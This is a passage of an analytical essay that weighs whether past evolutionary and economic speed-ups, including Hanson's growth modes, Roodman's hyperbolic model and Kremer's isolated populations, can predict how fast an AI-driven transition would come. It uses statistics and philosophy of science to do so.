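Observers are certain to find a line of successes in their own ancestry but may not find another, so a repeat on another branch of the tree of life is better evidence than a step in human ancestry. Suppose clever molluscs evolve on either 10% or 90% of the planets that have observers. Finding octopuses on Earth then favours the higher figure by 9 to 1. We can't use the same calculation to estimate how often human-level intelligence evolves, because every planet with observers has it.

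Evidence from side branches is still partly subject to selection effects. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Any lucky event before then helped both lineages. Shulman argues in slides on animal intelligence that the repeats suggest nothing extremely difficult stood between the first animals and minds like an octopus's, but do not show how hard it was for nervous systems to evolve in the first place.

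The failures are also a biased sample. If octopuses had built cities 50 million years ago, humans might never have evolved. Human historians should therefore expect to find that no other clever animal has built a civilization, even if many would have done so eventually. Counting octopuses as a failed transition makes new optimizers look somewhat weaker than they are.

### Minds, farms and scripts

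Complex cognition evolved separately in at least four groups: apes, elephants, crows and octopuses. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and those of elephants about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food, without training. Octopuses use tools and have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles.

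These cases are only partly independent, since all four groups inherited neurons and three of them inherited the vertebrate brain. The same is true of eyes, which evolved many times but use related light-sensitive proteins and some of the same control genes.

Of these groups, only the human branch of the apes went on to change the world much faster than before. If the optimizer on Yudkowsky's list is a clever brain, it usually led to little speedup. He could reply that he means a brain with language, which does change how the search works, but that leaves only one case.

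Farming has more origins. The botanist Nikolai Vavilov identified eight separate centres of crop domestication in 1926, according to *Management and Utilization of Plant Genetic Resources for a Sustainable Agriculture*. He looked for places with many varieties of a crop, its wild ancestors and a long history of growing it. The last requirement would exclude a region where people took up farming and then abandoned it, so even this list favours places where farming lasted.

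Settled life often followed domestication. *Unravelling domestication* dates the first signs of domestication in millet to about 6,500 years ago in northern China, and in rice to about 6,000 years ago in central China. People there began living in permanent villages at nearly the same time. Cities appeared in both the Old World and the Americas, which had almost no contact, so at least these two cases are separate. Britain had farming by about 4000 BC, but only because immigrants brought it from the continent, so it is a case of adoption rather than invention.

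The timing of farming suggests a shared cause. All eight origins fall within roughly the last 12,000 years, after people had lived by hunting and gathering for most of 200,000 years. If each origin had been equally likely at any point in those 200,000 years, the probability of all eight falling in the last 12,000 would be (12,000 / 200,000)⁸, or about 2 in 10 billion. The end of the last ice age is an obvious candidate, though *Unravelling domestication* argues that no single cause can explain farming in places as different as tropical forests, deserts and high mountains. Whatever the cause, we can learn less from eight inventions that depended on the same conditions than from eight unrelated ones.

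Scholars generally accept three independent inventions of writing: in Mesopotamia before 3000 BC, in China by about 1200 BC and in Mesoamerica during the first millennium BC. Egyptian writing is about as old as Mesopotamian, and scholars disagree about whether the Egyptians borrowed the idea. Mesoamerica is the safest case of independent invention, because the idea of writing could have travelled overland between Mesopotamia and China.

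Farming came before writing in all three regions. This fits Hanson's view that farming led to writing, but it also makes the effect of writing hard to separate from the effect of the dense societies that invented it. Modern science arrived more than 4,000 years after the first Mesopotamian texts. The Spanish conquest ended the independent development of the Mesoamerican scripts after only roughly 2,000 years.

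### Kremer's isolated populations

Kremer found something close to an experiment in human history. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice sheets raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between five regions, whose inhabitants then had almost no contact until about 1500. He assumes that all five started with similar technology and the same population density, so larger regions had more people. If each person is equally likely to invent something, larger populations should make more inventions. Better technology then supports more people, who make still more inventions.

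The technology of 1500 matches this prediction. The Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australia, where people hunted and gathered, came third. Tasmania lacked several mainland tools, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes Tasmania's isolation as the longest known in human history. On tiny Flinders Island, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off.

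Kremer also used a formula to predict population density. A region with land area *T* and initial density *d₀* should after *t* years have density

*d* = 1 / (1/*d₀* − *ktT*),

where *k* combines how inventive each person is with how strongly technology raises population. He chose *k* to match the Old World and then calculated the densities of the other inhabited regions.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Kremer's prediction |
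|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | 0 | none given |

The formula correctly implies that density in Australia and Tasmania would hardly rise above the initial 0.031 people per square kilometre, but it underestimates density in the Americas more than sixfold. The fit to the Old World is also very sensitive to *k*, because the two terms in the formula's denominator almost cancel. With *k* 1% higher, the formula would predict infinite density in the Old World before 1500.

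Kremer says that if technology were unrelated to population, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in order of size by technology would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island. But large regions also contain more climates and more wild species that people can domesticate, so they might have developed farming earlier even if the number of inventors made no difference. The ranking is consistent with either explanation.

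The population figures are less well supported than the ranking by technology. Kremer acknowledges that his numbers for the Americas and Australia are at the low end of a wide range, though he thinks higher ones would preserve the order. For Tasmania, nineteenth-century estimates of the population before European contact ran from 2,000 to 20,000. The highest implies 0.29 people per square kilometre, about 11 times Kremer's figure for mainland Australia. The mainland would then need more than 2 million people to remain more densely populated than Tasmania. Kremer also gives Flinders Island an area of 680 square kilometres in his text and ten times that in his table, although it is the smallest region either way. He repeats the claim that Tasmanians could not make fire, which other researchers have contested.

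The comparison is most useful to the argument about optimizers because all five populations had human brains and language. They shared the same optimizer, yet their outcomes ranged from dense cities to extinction. Yudkowsky's account of search speed allows for this, since he lists the resources of a search separately from its structure. But it means we can't infer how much faster things will go from the arrival of a new optimizer alone.

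### How stalled cases change the count

A forecaster might use Yudkowsky's list to estimate how often faster change follows a new optimizer. It did in all five cases on the list, but this is weaker evidence for a high rate than it seems, because a true rate of 55% would produce five successes in a row about one time in 20.

The table below shows how the share changes as the forecaster adds cases. In the second row, Kremer's five regions replace the single entry for human brains, and a region counts as a success if its population density rose substantially after 10,000 BC. Only the Old World and the Americas pass. The third row adds three animal lineages in which clever brains led to little. The last row adds three hypothetical replicators that appeared early in Earth's history and died out, to illustrate the effect of failures that nobody can find.

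| Cases counted | Followed by faster change | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's five | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| With human brains counted in five regions | 6 | 9 | 67% |
| With octopuses, crows and elephants | 6 | 12 | 50% |
| With three lost replicators (illustration) | 6 | 15 | 40% |

A defender of the original list could reasonably dispute some of these entries. Population density is a harsh test of whether culture is faster than natural selection. The Tasmanians probably invented a simple boat about 4,000 years ago, and evolution rarely produces a complex new design in so short a time. If the test is how quickly new designs appear, human culture was fast in all four regions that still had people in 1500, and the share in the second row rises to eight out of nine. The three animal lineages might also count as one case because they share ancestry, or as none if the rule requires language.

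These choices are reasonable if the forecaster makes them before looking at the outcomes. They give shares from 40% to 100%. Most of that range comes from how the forecaster defines "optimizer" and "faster change", and finding more fossils would not settle either definition.

### Transitions with no known repeat

The search adds cases for clever brains, farming and writing, but natural selection remains a single case. The palaeontologists David Raup and James Valentine estimated that life could have started at least ten times with only one line surviving. But every known organism belongs to that line, so there is no second origin to study. The genetic code and the eukaryotic form of sex also have no second origin to study, although gene exchange between bacteria would count as a repeat of sex under a looser rule.

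Language is a more surprising exception because it evolved too recently for billions of years of lost evidence to explain why we know of only one case. Vermeij thinks language is so useful that it would evolve again, according to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have arisen several times among our extinct relatives before modern humans took over the niche. Researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

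Modern science and industry also have only one known origin. Hanson observes that scientific thinking appeared in many places without much effect, so only its combination with sustained rapid growth is unique. We are unlikely to find a second case in the human record, because once Columbus's voyages reconnected the Old World and the Americas, an invention made in one could reach the other before anyone there had time to make it independently.

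## Predicting the next speed-up from the earlier ones

The strongest version of the argument uses measured economic growth. A forecaster can estimate the world's output in the same units before and after farming or industry began, and calculate how much faster it grew. A milestone chart records only dates, and using one requires judging whether the invention of writing mattered as much as the evolution of sex. But the growth record goes back only about 2 million years and contains just two large speed-ups.

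### Hanson's growth modes

A growth mode is a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fits three growth modes, hunting, farming and industry, to the history of world product. World product is humanity's total output, which Hanson measures by the number of people it could support at subsistence level.

Most of Hanson's figures come from the economic historian Bradford De Long, who estimated past output from past population. That is reasonable for most of history, because people lived close to subsistence and extra output mainly led to more people. For dates before 10,000 BC, De Long had relied on a single forty-year-old source. In the May 2000 revision of his paper, Hanson replaces those figures with two newer ones: about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC.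 The whole series has 54 points.

The hunting mode therefore depends on very few numbers. If the population grew from 10,000 to 4 million in 2 million years, it doubled 8.6 times, or about once every 230,000 years. The estimate of half a million fits this rate well, but it may be wrong. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that the population density behind the estimate implies 9.65 million people. When he wrote to Kenneth Weiss, who had published the estimate in 1984, Weiss readily assumed that his paper contained an error. If the larger number were correct, the population would have fallen over the rest of the period, and there would be no steady hunting mode to compare with farming.

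Hanson tried two ways of combining the modes. The simpler one adds up four exponential curves, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. He could not find a natural interpretation for the 58-year curve, which seems to be there only because the change from farming to industry was gradual. He prefers a formula that needs only three curves:

output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*),

where *x* is the old mode, *y* is the new one and *a* controls how sharply one replaces the other. When *a* is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. When *a* is large, the bigger mode accounts for almost all the output, so the switch is abrupt. When *a* is close to zero, the switch is very slow. The best fit puts *a* at 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other.

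| Mode | Doubling time in the preferred model | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

Hanson's later article for general readers, *Economics Of The Singularity* in IEEE Spectrum, uses different numbers. It gives doubling times of about a quarter of a million years, 900 years and 15 years, and speed-ups of about 250-fold and 60-fold. Most of the difference comes from the industrial doubling time. The economy was doubling roughly every 15 years, whereas 6.3 years is the doubling time it should eventually reach if the preferred model is right.

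Growth since 2000 does not support the faster figure. By Hanson's formula, world product should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but in Roodman's data it only doubled. De Long's preferred series includes a fourfold gain from new kinds of goods between 1800 and 2000, which Roodman leaves out. Adding a gain at the same yearly rate to Roodman's data would raise the growth to only about 2.3-fold.

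Hanson ran a similar test himself, using only data up to 1900 to predict the twentieth century. World product grew 37-fold. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold. With the shorter record, the preferred model gave almost the same industrial doubling time as with the full record, but it put the transition 40 years too late. He concluded that his timing estimates are less reliable than his growth-rate estimates.

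Hanson's forecast is more cautious than some summaries of it. He says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time of days. His forecast also changed a good deal as he revised the curve he fitted to the history of the world economy. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) gave an expected doubling time between one month and four years. By May 2000, his preferred model gave 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

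### How well two speed-ups predict a third

Forecasting the next speed-up from past ones requires an assumption about how they are related. The Foresight Institute notes that Hanson guesses that the next jump will fall within the range of the earlier ones. A statistician might make the weaker assumption that all the speed-ups, including the next, are random draws from one distribution. Since speed-ups multiply the growth rate, it makes sense to assume that their logarithms follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

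The natural logarithms of 250 and 60 are 5.52 and 4.09. Their mean, *m*, is 4.81, which corresponds to a 122-fold speed-up. Their standard deviation, *s*, is 1.01. A prediction interval, the range that should contain the next draw with a chosen probability, is

*m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*),

where *n* is the number of past draws. The multiplier *t* allows for the fact that the forecaster has estimated the spread from so few cases. With two draws, it is 3.08 for an 80% interval and 12.7 for a 95% interval.

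The 80% interval runs from 2.7-fold to 5,500-fold. If the economy now doubles every 15 years, its new doubling time would be between five and a half years and one day. The 95% interval runs from 0.00002-fold to 800 million-fold. At the bottom of that range, the economy would take about 800,000 years to double, longer than it took in the hunting era.

The interval is so wide because two numbers give only one measurement of spread, the distance between them. Even if speed-ups vary widely, two of them could be close together by luck, and a forecaster who has seen only those two cannot tell. If the spread were known, the multipliers would be 1.28 and 1.96. Converting the logarithms back into speed-ups also widens the range, since adding 2.3 to a logarithm multiplies the speed-up by ten.

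The next table shows what other assumptions would do.

| Assumption | 80% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-ups of 250 and 60 | 2.7 to 5,500 | 0.00002 to 800 million |
| Speed-ups of 246 and 144, from the preferred model | 45 to 790 | 0.5 to 68,000 |
| 250 and 60, plus 136 for the change from brain growth to hunting | 27 to 600 | 3.6 to 4,500 |
| 250 and 60, with the spread known to be 1.01 | 25 to 600 | 11 to 1,400 |

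The preferred model gives a much narrower interval because its estimates of the two speed-ups are closer together, although both pairs of estimates describe the same two events. Adding a third case narrows the interval even more at the 95% level. Hanson suggests the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years before humans appeared. But he admits that brain size is not directly comparable with world product, so including it raises the same difficulty as the lists of optimizers.

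To use the last row, a forecaster must know how much speed-ups vary in general. They might learn this from a good theory of what causes speed-ups or from the histories of many other planets, but not from two cases.

Hanson's range for the next speed-up, 60-fold to 250-fold, is bounded by the two earlier ones. If all three speed-ups are independent draws from the same distribution, normal or not, the third is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle one or the largest, so the chance that it falls within the range is only one in three. His article also gives a doubling time of a week to a month for the next mode, but dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks to three months. A week to a month fits better with the 6.3-year doubling time, which gives 9 to 38 days.

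Treating the speed-ups as random draws also ignores their order. In both of Hanson's sets of figures, farming brought a larger jump than industry. If the speed-ups kept shrinking by the same factor, the next would be 60 × (60/250), or about 14-fold, and the economy would double in about a year. The sum of four exponentials gives even less support for growing jumps, because its successive speed-ups are about 267-fold, 15-fold and 4-fold. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, but a forecast that AI will bring the sharpest speed-up yet requires the jumps to grow, and they shrank in the best measurements available.

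The calculation also leaves out some slowdowns that did happen, because Hanson picks only modes that grew faster than the ones before them. His speed-ups can therefore suggest how large the next acceleration might be, if there is one, but not how likely the next big change is to be an acceleration.

### When the next mode might begin

Hanson estimates the timing by counting doublings rather than years. In his article for general readers, the economy doubled nine times in the hunting era, seven times in the farming era and ten times so far in the industrial era. If eras last for similar numbers of doublings, he writes, the next transition seems overdue. Brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, and if the industrial era also lasts 16 doublings, the next era should begin by around 2075.

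This assumes that a mode has something like a natural lifespan. A forecaster could instead assume that a mode is equally likely to end during any doubling, however long it has already lasted. Call this unknown chance λ. The usual way to express ignorance about such a rate is to start with a probability proportional to 1/λ and then update it on the evidence. Hanson's preferred model has two completed modes, of 8.9 and 7.6 doublings, and a current one that has lasted for at least ten, which makes 26.5 doublings in total. The probability that the current mode survives *k* more doublings is then

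(26.5 / (26.5 + *k*))².

The exponent is 2 because two modes have ended. The formula gives a 13.5% chance that the industrial mode ends within two more doublings, which is about 40 years if each doubling takes 20 years. The median time remaining is 11 doublings, or about 220 years. The 80% interval runs from 1.4 to 57 doublings, or roughly 29 to 1,150 years.

The answer changes again if a mode becomes less likely to end the longer it lasts, just as a century-old company is less likely to close next year than a new one. A Pareto distribution, one standard way to model this, gives a median of about 176 more doublings before the next transition. The economy would have to grow by a factor of about 10^53 in that time, which seems physically impossible. That is a good reason to reject the Pareto model, but it comes from physics and not from the two completed modes, whose lengths fit all three assumptions.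 The next transition is overdue under one assumption, about two centuries away under another and thousands of years away under the third.

These dates also don't limit what other evidence can show. Suppose the precedents give a 13.5% chance of a transition within two doublings. Evidence about AI would raise that chance to 50% if the evidence were about six times as probable when a transition is that close as when it isn't.

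Steady growth today would be only weak evidence against a transition in a few decades. Hanson observes that each transition took much less time than the economy had previously taken to double. People in 1400 could not have learned from the growth of world product that industry was coming, and industry itself was not growing unusually fast then.

One objection is that two transitions are too few to establish a series. Farming and industry might have had separate causes, although calling them changes of "mode" or "phase" suggests that a common process produced both and will produce more. The timing formula depends on there being such a process and can't be used to test for one. If the process ended with industry, it will produce no further transition, and any finite waiting time the formula gives is wrong.

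Defenders of the calculation reply that every forecast needs a model. Someone who expects growth of 2% or 3% a year to continue for centuries is also extrapolating, and from only one mode. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks steady growth is the safe assumption if Hanson's pattern is rejected. But it does not make the pattern more reliable, and it justifies at most keeping a faster mode among the possibilities.

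The steadiness of the current mode is also disputed. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, grows by similar amounts instead of similar percentages. A quantity that rises by a fixed amount each year takes twice as long to double each time. Output also depends on labour and capital, so this finding does not settle how fast the whole economy will grow, but it makes converting 11 doublings into 220 years risky.

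Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used a model of saving and investment in which growth is slow while investors' impatience limits returns and can become fast once most of the world's wealth is invested. From the historical rise in saving, he estimated that the fast period might begin in about 150 years. In the same month, he used the growth modes to suggest an earlier transition, within about 50 years.

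### Von Foerster's doomsday

Many researchers doubt that there were separate modes. They think a single curve describes the whole record, with growth speeding up as the economy or population gets larger. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of world population in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", an article in *Science*.

In ordinary exponential growth, the growth rate stays the same however many people there are. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought this unrealistic, because people interact. They compete for resources, which slows growth, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. In Roodman's notation, their equation is

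growth rate = *s* × *N*^*B*,

where *N* is the population and *s* and *B* are constants. When *B* is zero, growth is exponential. When *B* is above zero, a larger population grows faster, and the solution is

*N* = (*sB*(*t\** − *t*))^(−1/*B*),

which becomes infinite at the date *t\**. If *B* is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so, as with Schmidhuber's halving gaps, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.

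The fitted version was

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

and 2026.87 is 13 November 2026. Roodman thinks they chose a Friday the 13th as a joke, though the rest of the calculation was serious.

The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3 billion, and 5.0 billion for 1990, when there were about 5.3 billion. For 2000 it gives 6.9 billion, but the actual number was just over 6 billion. For early October 2026, five weeks before doomsday, it gives about 1.7 trillion, while the world has about 8.3 billion people.

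The growth rate departed from the pattern well before the population did. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). Von Foerster's curve had it rising to 3.7% by 2000. Because growth in the 1960s had been faster than the formula required, the population stayed above the curve until the 1990s. A forecaster who checked only the population would have thought the formula was working for decades after its main assumption had failed.

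This failure shows that a forecast can closely fit 2,000 years of data and still fail if people start to behave differently. For most of history, better technology led to more people. In the last century or so, most of the world became richer while women had fewer children, and no one could have predicted that from the population figures up to 1960.

The equation may still be right about the earlier centuries despite this failure. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, finds hyperbolic growth in three long periods, the last from 1400 to 1950. One failed extrapolation is also too little evidence to estimate how often such extrapolations fail. Whether total output will also depart from the law remains open, since output can keep growing when the population does not. But anyone who moves the law from population to output after it has failed for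 population is choosing the case after seeing the result, and should say now what would count as a failure for output.

### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman fitted an equation of the same kind to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He prefers output to population because he thinks output better measures a society's capacity to innovate. His series starts with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends at $73.6 trillion.

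Roodman's main improvement was to include chance. Earlier researchers usually fitted a smooth curve and treated the distance between the curve and the data as error. In Roodman's model, random shocks hit the economy at every moment and affect everything that follows. A plague that halves output, for example, also leaves fewer people to invent things, which delays later growth. This let him simulate thousands of alternative histories and compare the real one with them.

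Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, ignoring the shocks, each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the one before. Starting from 2019, the median simulated history reaches infinite output in 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman does not believe that output can become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and thinks it could either accelerate greatly or collapse.

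The tiny probability is conditional on the model being right, so it should not reassure anyone who doubts the model. The predicted date also changes with more data. With Roodman's series only up to 2000, the median explosion date was 2031. Adding 19 more years of data delayed it by 16 years, to 2047. Hanson's best-fitting curve of this kind, using data to about 2000, reached infinity in 2004.

The starting date matters even more. When Roodman included estimates back to 1 million BC and yearly figures after 1950, the model gave a 98% chance that an economy starting at the earlier date would never explode. In all but one of 99 simulated histories, humanity failed to escape decline. Roodman suggests that the model may be badly incomplete, since it uses one set of constants for the periods before and after language, or that humanity's survival may be an example of the selection effect Carter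 described.

### Judging between the curve and the modes

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that the early data are too poor to establish one smoothly accelerating curve. If ancient population figures are largely guesses, they cannot show whether growth sped up gradually before the industrial revolution or stayed near one rate for thousands of years. He also cites radiocarbon studies suggesting that farming brought distinct surges of growth in different regions.

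Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates are widely used, acknowledged the guesswork involved, writing that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Estimating output requires further guesses. For dates before 1500 where he had only a population estimate, Roodman assumed that income per person rose along with population. As a result, his series shows average income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer.

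Roodman tested whether such errors matter. He multiplied the oldest figures by about 2.7, with smaller corrections for more recent ones, and in a separate test divided by the same amounts. The median predicted date of the explosion moved only to 2043 and 2050. This answers the worry that the early estimates are all too high or all too low, but not Garfinkel's main point, because smoothly changing corrections would not turn a gradual rise into a few sudden ones.

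Roodman replies that critics of the curve need an explicit statistical model too. Without one, any curve can be said to fit any data, because every difference between them can be called noise. A model is testable only if it specifies how the errors arise, for example by requiring each one to be independent of the last. Roodman criticizes most earlier work on long-term growth for not doing this, and finds an inconsistency even in Kremer, who came closest.

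By that standard, Roodman's own curve has a problem. For each date, he fitted the model to the earlier data and calculated where the actual observation fell among the simulated outcomes. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were above the 90th. The observations since 1990 were all low. If the model were correct, high and low results would be mixed at random, but they come in runs, as one would expect if industry brought a real break followed by a long period of steadier growth. Roodman accepts that the model cannot fully account for an event as large and sudden as the industrial revolution.

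This supports Hanson's description, but his closer fit to the data is weaker evidence than it looks. His sum of four exponentials has an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the single curve. But it has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple curve of von Foerster's kind has three, and extra adjustable numbers nearly always improve a fit. Hanson's models also don't specify how random shocks affect later growth, so they don't give a probability for the observed history to compare with Roodman's.

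A fairer test would turn both descriptions into full statistical models, fit them to the data up to 1500, 1600 and so on, and score each model by the probability it assigned to the following century's data. The result would still depend mainly on the industrial revolution and the years since, because the earlier figures are so uncertain.

The two descriptions disagree about what people should see before a speed-up. Roodman's curve implies that growth should already be getting faster, so the slower growth since the 1960s counts against it. Hanson's description has growth staying roughly steady until a new mode takes over, so the same slow decades are compatible with a transition in 2040 or in 2400. The recent data count less against his description partly because it predicts less about them. The two descriptions agree more about the distant future. If each new mode is about a hundred times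 faster than the last and all modes last for similar numbers of doublings, the modes arrive ever closer together, and Hanson's sequence, like Roodman's curve, reaches infinity in a finite time.

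## Whether a causal explanation can make up for having few cases

A forecaster who knows why something happens needs far fewer examples of it. Two measured speed-ups are almost useless as a sample, but defenders of the argument from past optimizers can reply that they never meant them as one. On this view, the real evidence is a causal account of what makes any search for designs go faster, and sex, brains and science only illustrate it.

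### How Fermi predicted the first reactor

Yudkowsky begins his 2013 paper with a case where this kind of reasoning worked. In December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team were stacking bricks of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. Nobody had ever made a self-sustaining nuclear reaction, so there were no past cases. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms or escape from the pile. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1.

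Fermi had calculated that *k* would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Rods that absorb neutrons held the reaction back while the team added layer 57. The team then pulled one rod out a little at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and settled at a new value. Before the last pull, Fermi announced that the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, until the team shut the reaction down.

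Someone who had only the earlier readings would have expected the level to settle again, and could not have learned from them how narrow the safety margin was. *k* had reached 1.0006, but about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, when the products of earlier splits break down, and the reaction grew slowly because it needed these late neutrons to grow at all. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the 14 doublings that took 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds.

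Fermi had no earlier reactors to study, but physicists had measured neutrons and uranium in many experiments, and he applied their results to a new arrangement of the same materials. A causal explanation lets a forecaster use evidence from other kinds of cases, so a defender of the optimizer argument has to say which cases supply that evidence. Yudkowsky says he does not mean that AI resembles uranium, and he admits that nobody understands thinking programs as well as Fermi understood neutrons. He hopes only to judge roughly whether self-improvement would die away or build on itself.

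Some parts of the problem do have well-measured cases. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, ran at 11.8 billion operations a second and had a rating of about 2,700. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power, so a better search method can be worth more than faster hardware. But giving a fixed chess program exponentially more computing power raises its rating only linearly. Yudkowsky lists other cases, including computer chips and scientific papers, whose curves have different shapes. He concludes we shouldn't expect one grand law for the returns on thinking. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a law of accelerating optimizers into his earlier essay.

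### Plotting designs against effort

Yudkowsky told Hanson in June 2008 that he was wrong to plot progress against time. Yudkowsky would instead plot the designs a search produces against the optimization that goes into it, because designs come from optimization, not from the passing of time. The two graphs have the same shape if the searcher works at a steady rate, but they have different shapes when the searcher itself changes.

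Yudkowsky's example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers were themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9 and the one after that 4.5, and the speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky uses this calculation to argue that a curve measured with human engineers should bend upwards once the engineers become faster. He does not believe the 36-month figure itself.

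Yudkowsky once put this to Kurzweil, who had a chart on which Moore's Law continued unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that machine superintelligence would keep the trend going. In Yudkowsky's view, that would require chips to become harder to design exactly as fast as their designers improved. He asks the reader to imagine minds that think a million times faster than people, completing a year of thought in 31 seconds. It is hard to believe that they would still need 18 months for the next generation of chips, though they would have to wait for factories and experiments.

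In 2013 he connected this argument with the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had observed that inflation was high when unemployment was low, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. This suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the data came from a period when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to hold inflation down. When it stopped trying, employers and workers began to expect inflation and plan for it, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that to predict the effect of a new policy, economists should model whatever stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

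Yudkowsky applies the Lucas critique to the growth record, which he compares to the Phillips curve. Everyone who contributed to that record had a human brain, so its pattern may not hold for minds with a different design. This is a good objection to any direct extrapolation, including Hanson's. However, it implies only that the old pattern may fail, and progress could then either speed up or slow down. To predict a speed-up, Yudkowsky also needs the claim that improvements to a mind do not quickly become harder to find.

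Yudkowsky's main evidence for that claim is human evolution. Natural selection worked on our ancestors at a roughly constant rate, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. So better brains apparently did not need exponentially more selection. In a footnote, he raises the objection that *Homo erectus* may count as a milestone only because it is old enough to have its own species name. The lists of transitions have the same problem. The most important quantity in his argument depends on two intervals between three chosen species, even though the argument was supposed to make the choice of cases unimportant.

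Yudkowsky's approach does have one clear advantage, since it allows different causes to have different effects. Suppose the next big invention is a series of drugs that each add five IQ points. He can well believe that the economy would then double about every seven years, but he finds it absurd to forecast a doubling time of one month both for the drugs and for an AI that rewrites itself. Hanson answered in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* that his estimate was unconditional. He is uncertain which inventions would have which effects, and doesn't claim that they would all have the same one. The two positions are compatible, since an average over possible inventions can be reasonable even if it fits none of them.

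### Popper on laws and trends

The philosopher Karl Popper had a more basic objection to laws of history. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the evolution of life on Earth is a single, unique process, so a description of it is one historical statement and not a law. He accepted that scientists may guess a law from one instance, even correctly, but said they have to test it on new instances before taking it seriously. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes his comparison with a caterpillar. Watching one caterpillar grow, however carefully, will not help anyone predict that it turns into a butterfly.

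If Popper is right, the problem is more serious than a small sample. Natural selection, sex, brains, writing and science are stages of one history, and each made the next possible, so studying them is more like watching one caterpillar for five weeks than watching five caterpillars.

Popper accepted some predictions. He thought that explaining an event requires a universal law and a statement of the conditions in which it applied. If a thread snaps, the law might be that threads of this kind break under more than one pound, and the condition might be that someone hung two pounds on it. A trend, unlike a law, lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Popper called treating trends as if they needed no conditions the "central mistake of historicism". His example was Marx's trend towards an accumulation of the means of production, which we would hardly expect to continue if the population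 were falling rapidly. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, similarly says trend forecasts are unreliable because we don't know what the trends depend on.

Popper thought that long-range predictions, such as those of eclipses, work only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he also argued that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. Since knowledge affects history, he concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either. His argument seems to apply to an AI takeoff, which would consist largely of new knowledge. But how fast people will make discoveries is a separate question from what they will discover, and chip-makers forecast faster chips for decades without knowing how they would build them. The philosopher Richard Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper had not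 shown that laws of social development are impossible or unknowable.

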